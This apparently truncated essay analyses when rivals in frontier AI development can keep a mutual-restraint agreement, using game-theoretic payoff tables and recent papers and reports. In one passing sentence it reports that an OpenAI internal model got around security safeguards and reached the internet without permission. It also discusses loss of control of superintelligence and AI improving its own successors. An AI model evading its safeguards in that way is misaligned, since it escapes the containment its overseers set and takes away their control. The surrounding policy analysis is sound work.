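# Conditions under which mutual restraint among rivals holds

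## What mutual restraint is and why rivals find it hard

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rivals all refrain from something that any one of them could gain by doing alone. Governments have tried it with battleships and cyberattacks, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for it in their own field. In July, more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories also acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down by itself. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models in his *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By early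 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, could point to no new laws and no real enforcement.

Companies that ask for a slower pace and keep racing may be insincere, but sincere companies could also end up racing. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have a simple model of how this happens. Political scientists have used it to work out when rival states cooperate anyway.

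### What counts as mutual restraint

A restraint agreement is a written or tacit understanding by which rivals each forgo something they could do alone. A breach (game theorists say "defection") is doing what the agreement forbids, openly or in secret. A breakout is a breach meant to win a lead before the others can respond. Restraint can be partial. Much of the discussion in 2026 concerns pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it.

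An agreement on mutual restraint serves a purpose only if every party prefers joint restraint to a general race and prefers advancing alone to holding back alone. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them, sets out both conditions.

Without the second preference, nobody is tempted, and the result is harmony. Oye's example is a world of convinced free traders, who need no trade treaty because each would keep the home market open whatever other countries did. AI developers would be in harmony if each thought its next model would be a waste of money. They would stop training with or without a pledge, so the stop could not be credited to a pledge.

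If even one party would rather see everyone race than everyone stop, the parties are in deadlock and have nothing to agree on. Oye repeats advice from Harrison Wagner, another writer on international relations, that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. This is good advice for AI too, because a company or government that expects to win a race may praise restraint and still prefer the race, so its public statements are weak evidence of what it wants.

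Mutual restraint differs from surrender, though the two can look alike from outside because in both a side stops competing. A defeated state that scraps its fleet on the victor's orders gets no matching limit in return, and it stays disarmed only as long as the victor can force it to.

One-sided restraint differs from mutual restraint because rivals may follow the example but have promised nothing in exchange for it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text) for its next model until at least January 2027. OpenAI had delayed training in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

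### The game with two parties

In the simplest version of the problem, two AI developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or advance, without seeing the other's choice. A developer's payoff is C if both hold back, T if it alone advances, R if both advance, and S if it alone holds back. The payoff includes everything the developer cares about, from profit to survival. The table below uses the illustrative values C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, with A's payoff first in each cell.

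| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by also advancing. Advancing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each, though they would have got 2.5 each if both had held back.

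Any game with the ordering T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. The police can prove only a minor charge, so if both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, he goes free and his partner gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does.

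Two motives drive the result, and they respond to different remedies. One is temptation, since A gains 0.7 by cheating when its rival complies. The other is fear, since A is 0.4 better off cheating than being the only one to stop when its rival cheats. Reassuring A that its rival will comply addresses only the fear. With these numbers, a developer that is certain its rival will comply gains more from a breach than one that expects its rival to cheat.

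Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Racing on both sides is an equilibrium here, since a developer that stopped by itself would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either developer could rise from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of its own interest, without an authority to enforce it, so the conduct it prescribes must be an equilibrium. No restraint agreement meets that condition in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A and B could sign an agreement the day before to hold back, because both prefer 2.5 to 1.0. But if nobody checks compliance or penalizes a breach, the agreement changes none of the four payoffs, and each developer still does better by advancing.

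### What can make restraint hold

Real rivals keep some agreements, usually because their situation differs from this bare game. Six conditions matter most: the order and size of the payoffs, repeated dealings, the visibility of a breach, the time left to respond to it, the number of capable actors (firms or states able to do the forbidden thing at a level that matters), and the presence of an enforcer. Oye's essay has three headings (payoff structure, the prospect of future dealings, and the number of players) and covers the problem of recognizing a breach under the second.

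In a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters, so a temptation of 32 leads to the same race as one of 3.2. The order would change if a lone lead were worth 2.0 instead of 3.2, perhaps because a rushed system would endanger its own builder. A and B would then each hold back as long as each expected the other to. This different game is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Oye considers cooperation more likely in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

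The sizes of the payoffs matter once the parties meet repeatedly or have reason to trust each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, joint restraint is far better than a race, and each side expects the other to cooperate. The parties can change some of these conditions themselves. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones would gain less from a surprise attack, so its rival has less to fear. But Oye notes that a party that restricts its own options often becomes easier to exploit.

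Repeated dealings give each party something to lose. If A and B choose again every year, A has to weigh the 0.7 it gains from a breach this year against the 1.5 a year it loses if B responds by racing from then on. But this works only if the game stays much the same from one round to the next, which Oye considered a demanding requirement. Military budgeting comes fairly close to meeting it, because when one state increases its budget, the other can still match the increase later. Deciding whether to launch a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage is nearly a one-time game, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterward. A lead in AI could resemble either case. A lead that brought a few months of extra sales would be like a bigger budget, while one that let its holder automate AI research and pull permanently ahead would be more like the attack.

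A party has to recognize a breach before it can respond. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a breach, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Basic Principles Agreement, which set out the terms of détente. Or one side may hide what it is doing. Both problems could easily arise with AI. A developer that delays a training run but keeps improving its existing models by other means might think it was pacing itself, while a rival might call that cheating. The injured party must also be able to change course, which Oye thought harder for governments than the simple game implies. For example, arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist canceling a weapon, even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's actions.

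Mutual restraint is harder to sustain with more parties. Negotiation takes longer, and it is more likely that at least one party cares little about the future or cannot tell compliance from a breach. Punishment also becomes harder to target. If only A and B are involved, A can respond to B's breach by racing without harming any other party. Among twenty developers, one that races in response to a single cheat also harms the eighteen that kept the agreement, and some of them may start racing too.

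Governments and companies can change these conditions. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argued that whether a party benefits from answering like with like also depends partly on the institutions within which the parties negotiate, and they called perceptions "always significant and often decisive". One of Oye's examples shows how an institution can help. Japan and the members of NATO limited sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. The committee kept a list of prohibited goods, so every member knew what counted as a breach and had no cause to retaliate over sales of anything else.

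### An enforcer and enough time

Oye wrote about states, which have no authority above them, but companies do have one. An external enforcer is a party outside the agreement, such as a government over firms, that can punish a breach. If a regulator could see every advance and fined each one the equivalent of 0.8, a developer that advanced would get 2.4 if its rival held back and 0.2 if its rival raced, compared with 2.5 and 0.6 for holding back. Each developer would hold back whatever it expected the other to do, and neither would need to trust the other. A fine of 0.6 would be too small, because a company that advanced while its rival held back would still come out ahead, by 2.6 to 2.5. Amodei has drawn the practical conclusion, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

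The response window is the time between the start of a breach and the moment when answering it no longer helps. A battleship takes years to build, so a government that learns of a rival's new hull has time to order one of its own. Software may allow much less time. Suppose B needs six months to notice A's breach, decide what to do and restart its own program. If A needs three years to build a decisive lead, A gets 3.2 for half a year and then falls back to 1.0 when B responds. If A needs only four months, B responds too late and A keeps the 3.2. The payoffs, the patience of the two parties and the quality of inspection are the same in both cases, and only the speed of the technology differs. When progress is fast, restraint therefore also depends on whether there is enough time to respond.

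The window might also shrink while an agreement is in force. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI may be approaching the ability to build its own successors. If AI systems speed up AI research, inspections that are frequent enough when the parties sign may be too infrequent a year later.

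### Who would have to hold back

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the main ones in the United States, and Meta competes with them. Chinese developers are some months behind. They release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter, and no later agreement can recall those copies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Oye's reasoning about numbers therefore applies even without counting governments.

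The US and Chinese governments could each enforce restraint on their own companies, but they are also rivals with no authority above them. Axelrod and Keohane wrote of multilevel games, in which the issues at one level may or may not be compatible with those at another, and AI fits that description. A US law that slowed every American developer equally could solve the prisoner's dilemma among those companies, but it would be one-sided restraint in the contest with China. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers already fear that slowing alone would give up the lead to China. The law would do nothing to remove that fear unless the Chinese government also bound its own developers.

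## Whether both sides prefer joint restraint to a race

Rivals who would all gain from holding back together can still face different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. Their problem depends on how each ranks its four payoffs: C if both hold back, T if it alone advances, R if both race, and S if it alone holds back.

### Five ways to rank the payoffs

A party that prefers joint restraint to a race (C > R) may still be tempted to advance alone, or afraid of stopping alone. It is tempted if advancing alone would be better for it than joint restraint (T > C), and afraid if stopping alone would be worse for it than a race (R > S).

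A party with both the fear and the temptation is in a prisoner's dilemma. A party with only the fear is in a trust game. One with only the temptation is in a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash is worst for both, so a driver who is sure the other will keep going does better to swerve. A party with neither motive is in a game called harmony, and one that prefers a race to joint restraint is in a game called deadlock.

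| Game | Ordering | What a party does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | Races, and would not want a joint halt | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Races whatever its rival does | Enforcement |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | Does the opposite of its rival | Deciding who yields |
| Trust game | C > T and R > S | Does the same as its rival | Reassurance |
| Harmony | C > T and S > R | Holds back whatever its rival does | None needed |

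A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can look alike from outside, because a frightened party races in both. In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself threaten other states, whose countermeasures leave everyone less secure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that Jervis analyzed this dilemma both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. A government that wants only safety may build the same data centers as one that wants supremacy, and its rivals cannot easily tell which of the two they are facing.

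### How the value of survival changes the game

The ranking depends partly on how much a country has to lose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, builds a country's payoffs from four formulas:

- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Y is the value a country places on surviving, apart from any control over AI, and Z is the extra value of full control. If only one country advances, it gets all of Z and the other gets none. If both advance or both pause, each gets a share χ of Z. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is p₀, p₁ or p₂, depending on whether zero, one or two countries advance. A country loses c by developing AI and d by pausing.

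Gan sets Z = 4, χ = 1/2, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. With Y = 1, the formulas give the same payoffs that developers A and B had in their prisoner's dilemma. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the variations that follow try other values. They are a separate calculation, not Gan's results.

If Y is left as a variable, the payoffs are C = 0.9Y + 1.6, T = 0.8Y + 2.4, R = 0.6Y + 0.4 and S = 0.8Y − 0.2. R is greater than S only when Y is below 3, and T is greater than C only when Y is below 8. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when Y is below 3, chicken when Y is between 3 and 8, and harmony when Y is above 8.

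| Y | Risk with one racer (p₁) | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 20% | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Chicken |
| 10 | 20% | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | Harmony |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Trust game |
| 5 | 40% | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | Trust game |

As a country places more value on survival, it loses the fear of falling behind before it loses the temptation to get ahead. With Y = 5, a country would rather let its rival win than join the race and double the risk from 20% to 40%. But if its rival stopped, it would still race, because it would accept ten more points of risk for full control. Two such countries each want to race while the other stops, so each has a reason to look reckless. Neither can credibly threaten to answer a breach by racing, because it would then do better to stay paused. Greater concern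 about survival can therefore make an agreement harder to defend, at least until that concern is strong enough to remove the temptation too.

The last two rows drop the assumption that two racers are more dangerous than one. If a single racer already brings the full 40% risk, the game is a trust game for any positive Y. C is greater than T because the risk of racing alone outweighs the gain, and R is greater than S because stopping alone no longer reduces the risk.

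### The case that AI is a trust game

Several writers believe that the rivals in AI are already in a trust game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. They assume that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed state about to lose would have reason to attack before the winner finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow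 their own government. A state that puts survival first should therefore want nobody to build superintelligence, even if it could be the only one to do so.

Fear can still start a race between such states. In an example from the same paper, the US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as the loss of control. It therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10%.

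Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice, because joint restraint is so much better than a race that a state needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back. The confidence needed depends on the payoffs. With their illustrative payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. With the payoffs of 2.5, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4 in the table above, the threshold is 67%, and inspectors would have to provide much more reassurance.

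Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also conclude that the race to AGI is a trust game. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking.) They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they doubt that any opponent is, and they point out that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

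Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is less sure that this trust exists, and writes that without intervention AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma. Young proposes changing the payoffs by forming a consortium of developers who share safety work and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Members would benefit more as others contributed, and any member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours. Young shows that cooperation can then be an equilibrium, provided that checks are affordable, punishments are credible and the benefits of sharing are large enough. But governments and companies would first have to build the consortium. It would also speed up its members' work, so it is only partly a form of restraint.

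*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, uses a simple model to compare a country's expected gain from speeding up alone with the shared harm a rushed system would do. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. The expected gain is then 2. If the harm is below 2, each country is tempted to speed up alone, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, the harm outweighs the gain, and they are in a trust game.

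*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the temptation disappears once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. The risk has to exceed 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

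In both models, one racer is as dangerous as two. That is reasonable if, as the essay assumes, the first superintelligent system could prevent any later one from doing harm, because then only the winner's mistakes matter. But if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, a second project adds danger of its own. The essay's author accepts, in reply to a reader, that high levels of risk could then produce harmony instead of a trust game. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. For governments deciding how to respond to a rival's project, the danger their own project would add therefore matters as much as the total danger.

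*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, arguing that because winner and loser would suffer the same catastrophe, it cancels out of each side's decision and both race however large it is. This is right for a country that is sure its rival will go ahead and that one racer is as dangerous as two. In the last two rows of the table, R exceeds S by 0.6 whether Y is 1 or 5. But the catastrophe does not cancel out when a country compares advancing alone with joint restraint, because joint restraint avoids most of the risk. The argument therefore explains why rivals who distrust each other stay in a race, but does not show that they would break an agreement they trusted.

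### When one side is ahead

Most of these models give both rivals the same payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states, one of them ahead, that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Four variables matter: the size of the frontrunner's lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, the uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

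A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. That makes 15% a reasonable assumption, but 10% or 25% would be reasonable too.

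The variables lead to four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1). The first column gives the frontrunner's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The other columns give the range of costs, as multiples of the benefit of a safe win, that leads to each world.

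| Frontrunner's chance | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | none | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are level, but their formulas suggest that a modest lead is worse, because racing then multiplies the laggard's chance of winning by a larger factor. With a large lead, the frontrunner is safe enough to pause alone, but the laggard may see this as its opportunity. Reassuring the laggard would not help, since it already expects the frontrunner to pause. Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, but nobody knows what chance of winning that corresponds to.

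A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30% of the benefit of a safe win, a joint pause between equals would become possible at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology would have about the same effect, because neither side could be confident that a sprint would succeed.

### How leaders and publics see the risk

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how much harm losing control would cause, but real leaders act on their own beliefs about it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another study for RAND, Root (2026) first models the game between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, then finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Leaders who do not believe in those risks would still act as if they were in the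 original prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the risk is growing. Their evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and a May 2024 agreement by ten countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. But signing a declaration or setting up an institute requires far less of a government than giving up a lead, so this evidence shows that governments are concerned but not what they would sacrifice.

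The public is also worried. The LessWrong essay cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. These opinions change a side's preferences only if its leaders share them or expect to face consequences for ignoring them.

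According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". By the essay's rule, 10% is enough for a trust game if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A leader who considers it only four times as bad would still be tempted to race until the risk reached 20%. One reader of the essay suggested that leaders might value winning so highly because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

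A company's decision to keep racing does not show whether it expects to benefit from AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper, presents an economic model in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Governments may see less risk than the trust-game argument requires, or a bigger prize. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Under Gan's formulas, either belief can turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Take the trust game with Y = 1, in which racing brings a 40% risk whether one country races or two. If a government puts this risk at 20%, it is back in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2 and C = 2.5. The same happens if it accepts the 40% risk but values control at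 8 instead of 4, which gives T = 4.6 and C = 4.3.

A still more optimistic government could be in deadlock. If it believes that racing adds nothing to the 10% background risk, and that it would end a race with three-quarters of the control, it expects 2.8 from a race and 2.5 from joint restraint. It would then refuse even an agreement that its rival was certain to keep. Both governments could be this optimistic at once. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its abilities can't be measured precisely, so each side may reach its own conclusion about who is ahead.

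There is less evidence about how China's leaders see the matter. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, though the essay's author is unsure what to make of it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, and China's leaders would hold back as long as they expected the United States to do so, American declarations that the race must be won could give them a reason to join it.

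## How much a party gains by moving alone

A party's temptation to break a restraint agreement is T − C, where T is its payoff from advancing alone and C is its payoff from joint restraint. This difference was 0.7 for developers A and B. It depends on how much the prize is worth, how likely a breach is to win it, how long the lead lasts, and how much extra risk the party brings on itself.

Gan's formulas, which give the same payoffs, quantify each part of the gain. Going from half of the control over AI to all of it adds 1.6 to the party's payoff, after allowing for the 20% risk of catastrophe. The breach raised that risk from 10%, which subtracts 0.3, and developing AI subtracts 0.6 more than pausing does. The net gain is 0.7.

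The figure of 1.6 applies when a breach is sure to win and the lead never ends. Suppose instead that a breach wins with probability q, the lead lasts for a fraction f of the time that matters, and the parties otherwise share control equally. The temptation is then 1.6qf − 0.9, which is positive only if qf is above 0.56. A breach with an 80% chance of success and a lead that lasts 60% of the time would not be worth it, because 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48.

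### Commercial and strategic prizes

A commercial prize is revenue and market share, which a company gains gradually and can lose to a competitor with a better model. A contract or a tax can also divide them. A strategic prize is power over rivals. Its extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A state with that advantage could keep it because nobody else would be strong enough to take it.

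Private investment in American AI is $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of a Stanford University report. Investors would earn some of that money back even under a restraint agreement, because companies could still sell existing models. The commercial gain from moving alone is therefore only the extra revenue from being ahead, and competition limits how long that revenue lasts. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A leading company can therefore charge a high price only for what its rivals' models cannot yet do, which gives it a reason to keep advancing.

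### Trading safety for speed

So far, each party's only choice has been to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that all race, and examines how much safety each would give up to win.

In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

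Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
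| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, the race is safer with less enmity, fewer teams and a smaller reward for cutting corners. More surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether taking a risk would change the result. If everyone's capability is known, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

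The teams in the model have no agreement to keep, so knowing more about their rivals can only help them race. Parties to an agreement also need to know whether their rivals are complying, and inspections that show this can make restraint possible. But an inspector who checks a rival's training runs will also learn how good its AI models are, so it is hard to provide one kind of knowledge without the other.

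### When a small lead decides the race

The party with the highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where d is its lead in score and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10.

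Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more from each bit of safety it gives up. It also changes how states' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects the danger. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while two states that learn they are close may become reckless. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, secrecy was more dangerous when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and public knowledge was more dangerous above that.

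The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case is good evidence that secrecy can provoke a rival, but weaker evidence about its effect on safety, since the main result was a bigger US arsenal.

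Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the US government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it put speed first. AI may be at a similar stage, because developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more compute and data. But developers who can predict their next model's test scores may still not know whether the model will provide an advantage over a rival state.

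### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that leads can be large and lasting. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, and AI models increasingly do this research themselves. A lead in compute therefore leads to better methods and then to better models, which help build their successors. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly. It also expects governments to put new AI abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, to military use in "weeks, not years". Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

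There is independent evidence that a lead can matter early in cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only a few American models had been shown to be able to do. Its developer planned to release the weights within days, which would make that ability available to anyone with enough hardware.

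Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. They suggest a state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, not just one. Armies also need large numbers of weapons, which factories would still have to build, however capable the model. Rivals can catch up by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They can also sabotage the leader's data centers, or bomb them if defeat looks imminent. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, its makers would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no state would have the advantage.

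Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, which removes the temptation to race alone. But they chose these numbers to illustrate a ranking, and a slightly higher estimate of what a lead is worth would bring the temptation back.

The dispute depends largely on whether the leader's AI can improve its successors faster than rivals can copy them. Theft is a serious obstacle to a lasting lead, because most AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop a determined state. But stealing a model does not provide the computing power to run millions of copies. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI researchers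 a country can run, a stolen model may not be enough to catch up.

Anthropic does not expect a single decisive moment either. Its paper describes an ongoing contest and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), a writer on education and AI, asks what exactly a country would lead in, since one might have the best models and another the most robots and factories. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China into the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Even a lead that would not be decisive could provoke such an attack, which is one of the risks a state takes by advancing alone.

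### How far apart American and Chinese models are

According to the research organization Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. On other measures, the gap looks tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it had "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) quoted the report's March figure of 2.7%. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave a figure of around 3% in October.

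A gap of many months can amount to only a few points on an easy test, because an older model scores almost as well as a newer one. In CAISI's results, the gap depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, its model seemed only about two months behind.

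The testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October 2026 by adding real software projects and more unpublished questions. In early December, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranked twelfth on the new one. 祁 suspects that American companies are pulling ahead because their AI is helping to improve itself. That is possible, but a change of test can't establish it, because the gap may have already existed without showing on the old test.

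A lead of about seven months is long enough to win customers and carry out a hacking campaign, but probably too short to turn a better model into a larger army. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, so the seven-month figure may be a poor guide to how long an advantage over everyone else lasts.

A state that is behind can be tempted to use a risky technology before it has caught up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that such a state will not do so if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. China's developers are clearly capable, so China's restraint would depend more on how hostile the two governments are to each other.

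### Making a breach less rewarding

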